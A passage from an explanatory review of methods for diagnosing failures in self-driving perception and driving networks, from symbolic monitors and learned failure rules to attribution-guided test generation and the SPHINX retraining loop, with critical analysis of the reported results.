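The reconstruction is weak evidence that the method can find an unknown cause, since Gilpin knew the cause and put its main symptom into the data. The disagreement between camera and lidar also comes from her simplified model of the car. KPBS (2019) reported that the real car combined radar, lidar and camera data through sensor fusion. The exercise does show that a program can assemble the reasons into an account that an engineer can check and dispute.

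### Planting errors in driving data

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a collection of sensor recordings from Boston and Singapore in which people labelled the objects. Such data contain few mistakes, so she added some. In each frame, she altered a random half of the objects, either by swapping the label or by changing the size by up to two standard deviations. She averaged the results of ten runs over 18,538 labelled objects.

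When the program reported every error that a monitor raised, it was right about 85.6% of the objects. This rose to 88.9% when it always trusted one subsystem, and to 93.5% when it used the safety goal to settle disagreements. Between the first method and the last, the share of objects with missed errors fell from 7.3% to 1.7%, and the share with false alarms fell from 7.1% to 4.8%.

The false alarms would matter more on the road, where far fewer than half of the labels should be wrong. Half of the objects in the test were unaltered, so false alarms on 4.8% of all objects mean that nearly one correct object in ten set off an alarm. If the same rates held where one label in a hundred was wrong, 10,000 objects would produce about 97 genuine alarms and 950 false ones. A team that built new tests around every alarm would spend most of its time on objects that had been labeled correctly.

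These figures measure whether the program detected an error, not whether its explanation was correct. The thesis includes a few of these explanations. When Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, the program reported that the object was too tall for a cone, which is correct and useful to a tester. But its conclusion was to ignore objects detected to the right, where the pedestrian was, which would be dangerous in a moving car.

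### From diagnosis to stress tests

Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal later described the method's symbolic explanations as a "debugging language" in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Debugging starts from an error that has already happened, but testers also want to provoke new ones. Falco and Gilpin addressed this second goal in *A stress testing framework for autonomous system verification and validation (v&v)* (2021). Later work by Gilpin cites the framework for the idea of testing autonomous machines with examples that are tricky or outside their usual domain.

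In her November talk *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Gilpin (2021) proposed a framework with two parts. One detects and explains errors, and the other generates new images for testing during development, such as images of fallen signs or shadows before tunnels. She argued that developers need generated examples partly because it would be unethical to collect real failures by driving into dangerous situations. She illustrated the proposal with generated images but did not measure whether the tests improved a driving system.

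### Changing the colour of a stop sign

To generate a useful test, a program needs information about what to change. In *Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* (2022), Amos-Binks and Gilpin took this information from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs of things. They queried ConceptNet, a large graph of commonsense knowledge, for "stop sign". The results included the facts that a stop sign is red and white, that people use it to control traffic, and that it stands at a street corner.

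For each property of an object that an existing program can alter, Amos-Binks and Gilpin's procedure makes changed copies of real images and gives them to the system under test. It then compares the results with how drivers would behave. As an illustration, they use hypothetical rates, with a defensive driver stopping at 95% of stop signs and an aggressive one at 50%. Their experiment tested only whether a classifier still recognised the sign when its colour changed.

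They started with 91 images of stop signs and picked 10 that had simple backgrounds and colours, showed the sign prominently, and had been classified correctly by ResNet-50, a widely used image recognition network. ResNet-50 has no category for stop signs, so "street sign" counted as correct. One of the ten images also contained a traffic light and was labelled "traffic light" instead.

For each image, the program computed a coloured mask, added it to the picture and classified the result with ResNet-50. It repeated this up to 30 times, separately for the red, green and blue channels. ResNet-50 mislabelled most images by the third or fourth change, and mislabelled 7 of the 10 in all three channels within 30. The wrong labels included "spotlight", "digital clock" and "bolo tie".

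The results for each channel are more informative than the total:

| Channel changed | Images misread by the fourth change | Images misread within 30 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Green | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Blue | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The red channel had the largest effect, as one would expect if the network relies on a stop sign being red. With only ten images, though, the difference between the channels could be chance. The experiment also did not compare colour with a property that should not matter. If a similar mask over the background had fooled ResNet-50 just as quickly, the explanation would be that the network is fragile in general, and colour would not deserve special attention as a stressor.

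The failures are striking because the network should have handled such easy pictures well. But Amos-Binks and Gilpin chose simple pictures partly because their method can fail on busy ones, so the result gives no failure rate for the other 81 images, let alone for signs on the road.

The masks only roughly approximate weathering. Sunlight fades a sign's paint over years, whereas the program changed pixel values until the label changed. The third change does not correspond to any particular age of sign, so a tester cannot tell whether it represents a slightly faded sign or one so faded that any road authority would take it down. Comparing it with photographs of signs at known stages of fading would answer this.

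A wrong label also does not establish that a car would fail to stop. The experiment involved no driving, real or simulated, and ResNet-50 is a general image classifier, not a driving system. A car approaching a junction captures the sign in many frames and may also have the junction on a map. Amos-Binks and Gilpin did not retrain the network on altered signs and test it again, so the experiment covers only part of the inner loop.

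An explanation can identify a possible stressor before anything has gone wrong. A knowledge graph can be used to find changes that a person would recognise, such as a faded sign, whereas a search over raw pixels often finds noise patterns that would not occur on a real road. Facts about location could also help testers choose scenarios. If stop signs normally stand at street corners, a tester might try one somewhere else, and Amos-Binks and Gilpin suggest one painted in a mural on the side of a building.

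The graph's weakness is that it records what people know about stop signs, which may have little to do with what the network uses. ConceptNet's top results also include the Dutch word for a stop sign, which gives a tester nothing to change, and none mentions a branch hanging in front of the sign. Mistakes also carry over into the tests. Amos-Binks and Gilpin give the shape of a stop sign as a hexagon instead of an octagon, and a program that took its shapes from such an entry would generate six-sided stop signs.

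Real failures could correct for some of this. Amos-Binks and Gilpin propose feeding objects that a system has misread in deployment into a generative model, which would produce similar objects, such as faded signs or patterns of shadow, for testing during development. They distinguish errors about an object, as when a Tesla took the moon for a yellow light, from errors about a whole scene, as with the truck carrying traffic lights. Tests based on the moon error need to vary the object's colour, shape and height above the road. In the truck case, the car identified the lights correctly, so the tests have to vary how the objects relate to each other. Besides the misread image, the generator therefore needs someone to work out which property or relation misled the system and to state it precisely enough for a program to vary.

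## How do rules drawn from failures produce new test scenes?

A learning program can help find the property that misled the system if it has enough scenes and a record of what each one contained. It searches for a short rule, such as "the other car is less than nine metres away", that holds in many of the failed scenes and few of the others. The tester then adds the rule to the scene generator and runs the generator again, so every new scene satisfies the rule.

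Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, tried this on an object detector. They generated scenes with Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes that draws random values for any details left open. One of their programs puts the ego car at a fixed spot and another car somewhere on a traffic island, facing up to 90 degrees to either side, and sets the time between 6:00 and 18:00. Lines that begin with "require" add conditions, such as the other car being 5 to 20 metres away, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks one.

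The video game Grand Theft Auto V turned each scene into an image, and SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars, processed it. The game also supplied the true position of every car, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Kim and colleagues scored each image by combining precision *P*, the share of predicted boxes that were right, with recall *R*, the share of cars found:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

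An image passed if its score was above 0.8. This oracle is stricter for scenes with fewer cars. If the detector misses one of two cars and makes no other mistake, the score is 0.67 and the image fails. If it misses one of four, the score is 0.86 and the image passes, even if the missed car is the one cutting in front.

Kim and colleagues learned rules with two methods. A decision tree splits the scenes by one feature at a time, choosing the splits that best separate passes from failures, and each path through the tree is a rule. The other method, called anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the result the same when the other features vary. Running the game for every variation would have taken too long, so they used a simpler model trained to predict the detector's result from the scene's features.

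### Four scenarios in a video game

For each of four scenarios, Kim and colleagues learned rules from 950 generated images and tested them on another 950. They then added the failure rules to the Scenic programs and generated 500 new images from each refined program. The table gives the best result for each scenario.

| Scenario | Main conditions in the failure rule | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
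|---|---|---|---|
| A car crosses a traffic island | Car within 8.84 metres; one particular vehicle model | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hides another at a T-junction | Nearer car within 11.3 metres | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge, with the sun rising ahead | Before 8:00; "neutral" weather; limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cuts in while another strays over the centre line | Particular models for three of the cars; narrow ranges of paint colour for two | 10.4% | 57.3% |

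Kim and colleagues ran trees and anchors, each with and without information about the network's internal activity, and these results come from the best of the four methods in each scenario. Anchors without that information did best in three scenarios. A tree with it did best in the second scenario, but the same method produced a failure rate of 9.9% in the fourth, no better than the original program. A tester couldn't have known in advance which method to trust, so testing with new images is an essential part of the procedure.

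The second scenario improved least, probably because of pedestrians. The game placed them near the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues could not control the pedestrians or get data about them from the game. A rule can use only recorded features, so adding more images would not have produced a rule about pedestrians.

Testers can sometimes calculate a missing feature from others. Kim and colleagues used the cars' coordinates to calculate the distance between two cars, and added it as a feature. In a supplement to the later conference version, Kim, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) explain that they could not extract the lanes or traffic lights from the game's map. Without lane data, their method could not produce a rule about a car in the wrong lane.

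### Failures outside the rule

A rule can raise the failure rate and still miss many of the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 scenes fail, and that a rule covers 80 scenes, of which 56 fail. If new scenes that fit the rule fail at the same rate, adding the rule to the program raises the failure rate from 10% to 70%. But the other 44 failures are among the 920 scenes outside the rule. The next 1,000 scenes would contain about 700 failures, but none from the part of the scenario space where those 44 occurred.

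Repeating the process makes this worse. If each new rule again covers 56% of the failures that the current program can produce, the program can produce only 31% of the original failures after two rounds and 18% after three. To estimate how often the system fails overall, the tester has to weight each group's failure rate by how common the group is, which gives 0.08 × 70% + 0.92 × 4.8% = 10% rather than 70%.

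Kim and colleagues report that the failure rules they learned had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero. In the traffic island scenario, for example, the rule allows only one of the game's 14 vehicle models. If the program picks models evenly, at most 7.1% of its scenes can satisfy the rule. Of the scenes that do, 87.2% fail, so failures that satisfy the rule make up at most 6.2% of all scenes. Since 34.7% of all scenes fail, the rule covers at most about 18% of the failures.

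Kim and colleagues argue that their rules are not narrow, and calculate that the refined programs keep between 69% and 96% of the original feature space. Those percentages can't be the share of scenes that satisfy the rules. If the program in the fourth scenario draws models and paint colours evenly, the three required models would occur together in one scene in 2,744 (14 × 14 × 14), and with the required colours in about one in 180,000. The rule may be accurate, but a team would learn little from it about the detector's other failures.

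One remedy is to reserve part of the budget for scenes outside the rule. Scenic can do this with a "soft" requirement, a condition that the program enforces only with a chosen probability (Fremont, 2020). In the invented example, a probability of 80% would put about 816 of the next 1,000 scenes inside the rule, including a few unrestricted scenes that satisfy it by chance. The tester could expect 571 failures inside the rule and nine outside. At 50%, the expected failures would be 378 inside and 22 outside. The better setting depends on whether the team needs more examples of a known problem or is still looking for others.

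The tester can also set aside the 80 scenes that the rule covers, learn a second rule from the other 920, and keep each rule as a separate scenario. If no short rule fits the 44 remaining failures, they may have several causes, or a cause that nobody recorded.

### Features that stand in for the cause

Kim and colleagues also learned rules for success. For the traffic island, the best rule was that the scene's x coordinate, its position along one axis of the game's map, was at least −198.1. Images that satisfied this rule passed 89.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% overall. The rule would be useless with the ego car on another street, because the coordinate mattered only as a sign of distance. The ego car was always in the same place, so a value that high meant the other car was more than about 11 metres away.

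The 8:00 limit in the merging scenario is probably similar. Kim and colleagues chose a spot where the sun rises in front of the ego car and causes glare, so early in the day the sun was low and in the camera's view. On a road facing west, the same rule would produce scenes with the sun behind the car and leave out the evening, when the sun is in front. The tester could replace the hour with the angle between the sun and the camera, but would still need a separate test to confirm that glare is the cause.

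Fremont narrowed down the possible causes of another failure, an image in which SqueezeDet had counted one car as three, by varying one group of features at a time and generating 150 variants for each group. Precision averaged 50.5% when only the background changed, so the mistake often persisted, but rose to 80.3% when the car's model and colour changed. In further rounds, closeness to the camera and viewing angle also mattered, and the car's model made little difference when the car was close.

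### From a rule to a repair

Kim and colleagues left retraining the detector to future work. The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment by Fremont, which used the same kind of detector but with scenarios written by a person. It appears in the first version of *Scenic* (2018).

Fremont replaced 400 of the detector's 4,000 training images and retested the detector on 400 general images. Using new scenes of cars close to the camera as replacements raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4% but lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using scenes that also showed the car at a shallow angle raised precision only to 84.0%, and using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failed image lowered it to 78.7%. The broader scenario, without the angle requirement, seems to have produced better training images, although Fremont does not give the variation between training runs for these figures. In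 another experiment in the paper, precision varied by 2.3 to 6.1 points either way, enough to account for the smaller differences.

The first full test of learned rules followed by retraining was outside road driving. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) studied networks for cameras that watch the driver. Two classify which way the head is turned, and a third locates points on the face. The failures were in real photographs, which have no simulator settings from which to learn a rule.

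The SEDE method first groups the misread photographs by how similarly the network processed them. For each group, a search algorithm adjusts the simulator's settings until the network processes the simulated faces in much the same way as the photographs in that group. It then looks for simulated faces that the network misreads and, for each one, a very similar face that it reads correctly. The pairs help remove coincidences. For example, if both faces in a pair have blue eyes, eye colour can't explain why the network failed on only one.

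A rule learner called PART then compares the settings of the two sets of faces. One example rule is that the network fails if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees. A rule can omit a setting that matters. If the faces in both sets are looking up, the rule won't include that, even if the network fails only on such faces. SEDE therefore adds back the range of every setting the rule leaves out.

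SEDE started with 31 groups of failures and produced rules for 26. The simulators could not reproduce four of the others, and the search found no failing faces for the fifth, possibly because jewellery caused those failures and the simulator had none. Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 faces from each rule. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate than on random simulated faces. One head-pose network was correct on 87.0% of random faces but on only 6.2% to 79.8% of the rule-generated faces, depending on the rule.

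They then retrained each network with 50 new images per rule and compared the result with retraining on the same number of random ones. The figures are for accuracy on real photographs:

| Network | Original | Retrained with random images | Retrained with SEDE images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face points | 80.1% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 69.7% |

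The comparison with random images rules out the possibility that any extra training would have helped as much. The size of the gains is less certain because SEDE took its failures from the test photographs, and Fahmy and colleagues measured the improvement on the same photographs. For every method, they also retrained three networks and kept the one that scored best on those photographs. The head-pose networks were trained on real photographs of one person and tested on photographs of one other person. Testing on held-out photographs of many more people would show how much of the improvement extends to other people.

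### Rules for a car that drives

A detector processes one image at a time, but a driving failure can depend on how several vehicles move. Fremont also used Scenic for closed-loop tests in CARLA, with a simple driving program that had planning and control but no perception. The car turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light, and a run failed if the two ever came within five metres of each other. Of the 2,000 runs on each map, 21% failed on one and 17% on the other. Sorting the runs by junction showed that the car did worst where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 metres. In repeated tests there, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment.

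Neelofar and Aleti (2022) worked on a larger scale in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, with 28,946 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo, of which 12,930 were unsafe. They described each scenario by 61 features and used an algorithm to choose the ten that best separated safe from unsafe. Combinations of features mattered more than single features. For example, hard braking tended to go with failures when the traffic light was green or there was no light, but not when it was red. They attribute this to the vehicles behind, which are still moving at full speed unless a red light has made them slow down or stop.

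Finding such combinations takes a lot of data. Klück and colleagues, cited by Neelofar and Aleti, used decision trees and found that a scenario needs a combination of at least four parameters to have a high probability of a crash. If each of four independent conditions holds in half of all scenes, only about 62 scenes in 1,000 satisfy all four.

A tester building new scenes should give priority to features that are fixed before the car reacts, such as the traffic light or the number of other vehicles. Some useful predictors aren't things a tester can set. Hard braking, for example, is partly the car's own reaction and may be a response to danger as well as a cause of it. Another of the ten features is the distance to the nearest obstacle, but getting too close to an obstacle is already part of the definition of an unsafe run.

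Neelofar and Aleti also tested how well the chosen features predict the outcomes of scenarios held out of training. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.870, compared with 0.781 for the same kind of model with randomly chosen features. The small difference suggests that many features carry overlapping information, so quite different rules could fit the same failures about equally well. Testers can still save time by using the predictions to choose which scenarios to simulate first.

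Neelofar and Aleti plotted the scenarios on a two-dimensional map of the ten features to find gaps in the tests. The tests filled 32.7% of the area possible given the features' highest and lowest values. They recommend adding scenarios in the regions where failures are most likely, but leave generating those scenarios to future work.

Studies that both identify and generate corner cases are still less common than those that do only one. Of the 110 studies that Shimanuki and colleagues reviewed, 32 did both and 55 did only one. More recently, Parashar and Fan (2026) grouped failures by human-readable variables in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*. Two of their groups, for example, involve a work zone and another vehicle going straight, but one is at intersections and the other on highways.

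## How do a model's attention and internal concepts guide the search for failures?

A rule learned from failed scenes can contain only features that somebody recorded, such as the distance to another car. When the system under test includes a neural network, testers can also measure what happens inside it. An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that influence the network's output, and researchers often call these parts the network's attention. A program can use the map to alter the influential parts of a test first, instead of altering the test at random.

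Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, built a test generator on this idea. They tried it on three networks, which judge whether film reviews are positive, read handwritten digits, and steer a simulated car. In each case, the program describes the input by a small number of adjustable parts: the words of a review, the points that fix the curves of a digit, or the points that fix the course of a road. It then repeats these steps:

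1. Run the network on an input that it handles correctly, and compute an attribution map.
2. Use the map to give each adjustable part a score.
3. Pick one part at random, with better odds for parts with higher scores.
4. Alter that part slightly and run the network on the new input.
5. Save the input if the network fails. Otherwise, start again from the altered input.

The random choice in the third step keeps the tests varied, because a program that always altered the top-scoring part might keep producing the same failure.

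### Choosing which stretch of road to bend

The driving test used DAVE-2, a network published by Nvidia in 2016 that turns camera images directly into driving commands. It drove in the Udacity simulator, which is common in lane-keeping research. Each test was a two-lane road with 12 points along its centre line, and the weather and other conditions stayed the same. A run failed if the car left the road. Chen and colleagues generated 60 roads, dropped the five on which the car already failed, and allowed up to 30 alterations to each of the other 55.

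A single attribution map can't show which part of a road to bend, because the camera records many images along every stretch. The program therefore measures how much the map changes from one image to the next. If *H*ₜ is the map at time *t* and each map has *n* pixels, the change is

*D*ₜ = (1/*n*) Σ |*H*ₜ − *H*ₜ₋₁|

where the sum runs over all the pixels. A point's score is the average of *D* along the stretch of road that follows it. The reasoning is that quickly changing maps tend to accompany erratic driving. If three stretches had averages of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and the odds followed the scores exactly, the program would bend the third stretch half the time.

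The program then moves the chosen point sideways by half the road's width. Chen and colleagues tried moving it towards the half of the image with more attribution, towards the half with less, and to a random side. Their baseline was DeepJanus, an existing generator that moves points by the same distance but picks both the point and the side at random. The table gives the share of roads on which the car had failed after a given number of alterations. The *XMutant* figures are for Grad-CAM++, the type of attribution map that worked best in driving.

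| Alterations per road | DeepJanus | *XMutant*, random side | *XMutant*, side with more attribution | *XMutant*, side with less attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 49% | 36% | 42% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 75% | 87% |
| 15 | 65% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| 20 | 75% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The maps mainly saved time. After 10 alterations, the guided versions were well ahead, but after 30 the gap was only 95% to 84%, or about six roads. The saving is still useful because each alteration requires another drive in the simulator, and computing the maps adds little time.

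The paper's headline figures, up to 125% more failures and up to seven times faster, come from the digits. After 500 of the 1,000 alterations allowed, the best guided version had made the network misread 97% of the digits, compared with 43% for DeepJanus. The "seven times" is a ratio of areas under the curves of accumulated failures, and it describes only the first 100 alterations. By the end, it had fallen to about two. For driving, Chen and colleagues report 27% more failures, which matches the gap at 20 alterations, and a search about twice as fast. By the same ratio of areas, the best driving version scored 2.9 after five alterations and 1.35 after 30. Across the three tasks, 17 of the 21 guided versions found failures significantly faster than DeepJanus, and all four exceptions were in driving. (On film reviews, the gain reached 208% more failures, three times faster.)

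Using the maps to choose the direction of each change also helped with digits, but not consistently with driving. With one type of map, the network had misread 94% of the digits after 400 alterations when the map determined the direction, compared with 47% when the direction was random. DeepJanus had reached 35%. In driving, the choice of side made no consistent difference, and moving the point towards the side with less attribution did best after 10 alterations. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator, in which the same test can give different results from run to run.

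The gain in driving therefore came from choosing the stretch of road, and that choice uses only how fast the map changes, not what it highlights. A tester learns where to bend the road, but not whether a shadow or a faded lane marking made the car drift there. A simpler signal, such as the car's distance from the centre line, might pick out the same stretches without any map. Chen and colleagues measured that distance and found that guided alterations made the driving worse, while random ones made no significant difference. They did not use the distance to guide the search.

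Some evidence suggests that other signals would do better. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ways of predicting failures up to three seconds ahead, also with DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. One method was ThirdEye, the source of *XMutant*'s measure of map change. It caught 88% of failures on average, but about three in four of its alarms were false. Another method used an ensemble of 50 copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, and raised an alarm when the copies disagreed. It caught 94% of failures with 4% false alarms. The comparison isn't perfect, since the ensemble required newly trained networks, and predicting a failure is a different task from choosing a road to bend.

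*XMutant* also reports a validity rate above 89%, but that figure doesn't cover driving either. ChatGPT judged whether the altered film reviews still made sense, while an automatic checker and ten people judged the digits. The people recognised about 90% of the altered digits as digits, but only about 70% as the original digit. Where they saw a different digit, the network's "mistake" may have been correct. Chen and colleagues required only that a road start and end at different points, fit inside a fixed square, and not cross itself. These rules don't limit how sharp a bend can be, so some failures may show only that the car can't take a very tight bend at its usual speed.

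### Concepts inside the network

An attribution map highlights a region without identifying what in the region mattered. If it highlights a patch of road ahead of the car, the cause could be a shadow, a puddle or a lane marking, and each calls for a different test. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem as the difference between "where" and "what". In its example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary attribution map did not explain the mistake, but the CRAFT method traced it to the concepts of dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

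CRAFT finds concepts by cutting many images into crops and recording the activity of one layer of the network for each crop. Every crop gives a list of numbers, none of them negative, and these lists form the rows of a matrix *A*. The program then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, such that

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity that recurs across crops. Each row of *U* gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. No amount can be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other out. A person works out what a concept represents by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. The program ranks the concepts by how much the output changes when their amounts vary, and computes a separate attribution map for each. Fel and colleagues consider the ranking essential because the network may not use a concept that makes sense to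 people.

More recent work on driving networks uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied them to a planner with a single front camera. To find what a feature responds to, they used an image editor to make one change to a scene, such as adding a stop sign, while keeping the car's past motion and route the same. They also turned single features up and down, which moved the planned path or the braking steadily in one direction. A tester could use both checks before building any scenes to see whether a suspected stressor affects the planner.

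Such checks matter because much of the internal activity may have little to do with the scene. Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two histories of the car's motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. Most of the rest came from the route command and the car's motion. These shares depend on how widely the experiment varied each input, but they suggest a risk for testers, since a feature that is active before every crash may mean only that the car was going fast.

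Features can also help repair driving models. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) suppressed features associated with bad decisions in existing driving networks. Without retraining, the networks scored better on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Gagvani and colleagues used features to correct how their planner scores possible paths, which cut the error in its choices by 3.44%. Neither team built new tests around what the features reveal as part of these repairs.

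### Finding the moments that need a diagnosis

SPHINX, by Do and colleagues, includes that step and is the most complete version of the loop so far. It finds the moments in a simulated drive when something may be going wrong, uses one AI model to diagnose them and another to design new scenes from the diagnosis, and then retrains the driving network.

For each camera frame, SPHINX uses CRAFT to find the most important concepts and averages their attribution maps, giving stronger concepts more weight. It then calculates how much of the attribution falls outside the regions that matter for driving, such as the lanes and nearby vehicles:

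Γ = 1 − (attribution inside the relevant regions) / (total attribution)

If 80% of the attribution falls on the road and other vehicles and 20% on buildings, Γ is 0.2, whether most of that 80% falls on an empty stretch of road or on an oncoming car. Γ can therefore be low even if little attribution falls on the one vehicle that matters. If no data on the relevant regions are available, SPHINX leaves Γ out.

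The next signal is uncertainty. SPHINX runs the network several times on the same frame with random variations, sorts the resulting steering values into bins, and calculates their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that land in bin *i*. *H* is 0 if every run gives the same steering and 0.69 if the runs split evenly between two bins. SPHINX does the same for the throttle and the brake, and the uncertainty *U* is a weighted average of the three entropies. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are, so a split between slightly left and slightly right counts the same as a far more dangerous split between hard left and hard right.

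The source of the random variations probably matters too. Do and colleagues suggest an ensemble of networks, small changes to the input, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network. In tests by Grewal and colleagues, an ensemble of 50 networks scored 94 out of 100 for predicting failures, while the best version with dropout scored 76. Missed failures lower the score more than false alarms do.

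SPHINX also measures how abruptly the controls change from one frame to the next:

Δ = √[(change in steering)² + (change in throttle)² + (change in brake)²]

A weighted sum combines the three signals into one score for the frame:

ρ = λ₁Γ + λ₂*U* + λ₃Δ

The three signals have different scales, so the weights largely determine which frames score high. The paper doesn't give the weights, so another team would have to find its own.

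### From a diagnosis to a new scene

SPHINX marks every frame whose score exceeds a threshold and merges nearby marked frames into one event. It then takes the highest-scoring frame of each event and a set number of frames before and after it. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives this window of frames with the signals and the control log. The model labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and describes the type of failure, the visual evidence, the pattern in the controls, the other road user involved and the severity.

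A language model turns the description into a plan for a new scene, and a conventional program turns the plan into code for a simulator. The scene then has to pass three checks. It must load and run to the end in BeamNG.tech, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. Its movements must be possible within the limits of braking, steering and tyre grip. The other traffic must obey the rules of the road, so that any collision is the fault of the system under test. SPHINX repairs or discards scenes that fail.

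Another check discards scenes that no longer contain the condition that caused the original failure. For example, the diagnosis may be that the vehicle brakes late for an oncoming car, and a repair to the scene may make that car turn off early. The repaired scene would still run and be physically possible, but it would no longer test the diagnosis.

The traffic-rule check doesn't fit the experiments. Do and colleagues say it should exclude, for example, a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic, because a collision would then be unavoidable. But a wrong-way driver is one of their five test situations and the subject of their main case study. Taken literally, the check would also exclude drivers who run red lights, though a car on a real road has to cope with them. It would be better to check directly whether the car could still avoid the collision.

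Finally, SPHINX adds the accepted scenes to the original training data and retrains the network by its usual method. DAVE-2 learns by imitating good driving, so a failed run gives it nothing worth imitating. The case study mentions added examples of early braking and smooth steering but doesn't explain who or what was driving in them. If the competing methods did not get equally good examples, the comparison partly measures the quality of the examples, not only the choice of scenes.

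### Success rates against two baselines

Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two generators that don't use the driving network's internal workings. One is *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), which draws on a language model's general knowledge. The model describes a dangerous situation and splits the description into the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions. ChatScene then searches a database for Scenic code that matches each part, joins the pieces and runs the result in CARLA. After some runs, it narrows settings such as speed to the range that caused collisions.

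The other baseline, *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025), starts from recorded traffic and turns one or more surrounding vehicles into attackers. A language model writes code that picks the attackers, a simulator measures how often they cause a collision, and the language model uses that rate to revise the code. Another program predicts plausible paths for each attacker and selects the one most likely to hit the ego vehicle. The language model therefore gets feedback on whether an attack worked, but not on why the driving network failed to avoid it.

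Do and colleagues retrained four driving networks on scenes from each method, then measured the share of scenarios each network completed without an infraction. They averaged this share over five situations: a car cutting in, a car braking suddenly, a parked vehicle pulling out, a conflict at a junction and a wrong-way driver.

| Driving network | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
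|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

SPHINX also came first in every one of the five situations for every network. The weakest of its 20 individual results was 80.4%, while the strongest for LLM-Attacker was 79.5%. (The paper's description of the experiment lists a network called MILE in place of TCP.)

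The main problem is that Do and colleagues built the test by pooling scenarios from the three methods, so a network retrained on SPHINX scenes was tested on more scenes from the same generator, and possibly on some of the same ones. How much this helped depends on each method's share of the pool, which the paper does not report. If the retrained DAVE-2 passed every SPHINX scene and each method supplied a third of the pool, it would have had to pass 79% of the other scenes to reach 85.7%, which would be impressive. If SPHINX supplied 70% of the pool, passing 52% of the others would have been enough. The results therefore don't show how well the retrained networks handle failures that SPHINX did not generate.

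Zhang and colleagues also pooled scenes from all the methods they compared, but kept the routes separate, with eight for retraining and two for testing. On the two test routes, retraining on ChatScene scenes cut the collision rate from 55.9% to 4.3%, while the best competing method reached 13.5%. ChatScene did much worse in the SPHINX comparison, possibly because the driving networks there were harder to improve. The network that Zhang and colleagues retrained received no images, only four measurements, such as its speed and whether there was a vehicle ahead. Each paper's test may also favour its own method. Held-out scenarios from a source that none of the methods had used would help separate these explanations.

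Do and colleagues also report no test of whether retraining made ordinary driving worse. Slowing down early helps in all five situations, so a network that had simply learned to brake more often would do well in them, but it might also brake for no reason on an open road. Mei and colleagues checked for this kind of side effect by testing on 100 unaltered traffic scenes that they had kept out of training. Training with attacks by two vehicles reduced the crash rate in those scenes from 22.6% to 8.8%, and the car completed slightly more of its route than before. Do and colleagues ran everything in simulation, so their results don't show whether the retrained networks would brake any earlier with images from a real camera.

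### The wrong-way driver

The main case study follows one failure through the loop. A car comes towards the ego vehicle on the wrong side of the road. In the frames that Do and colleagues show from 170 to 179, the driving network steers almost exactly straight ahead and does not brake, and its throttle rises from 0.07 to 0.12, where 1 is full throttle. In frame 180 it brakes fully, too late to avoid the collision.

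Between frames 179 and 180, Δ is 1.01, almost all of it from the brake. In the earlier frames, the controls hardly change, so Δ must be close to zero. Δ jumps when the car reacts, but it would jump just as much if the car braked hard in time to avoid a child. The failure is that the car didn't react in the earlier frames, so the window has to reach back far enough to include them.

The vision-language model labelled the driving "hesitant". The case study then breaks the failure into four problems, each with its own new training data:

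- **The car doesn't slow down as it approaches the junction.** The new scenes keep the same junction but require early braking.
- **The network's attention is spread over the road and buildings.** The new scenes keep the oncoming car and vary the background.
- **The car commits to an evasive move too late.** The new examples show early and steady steering.
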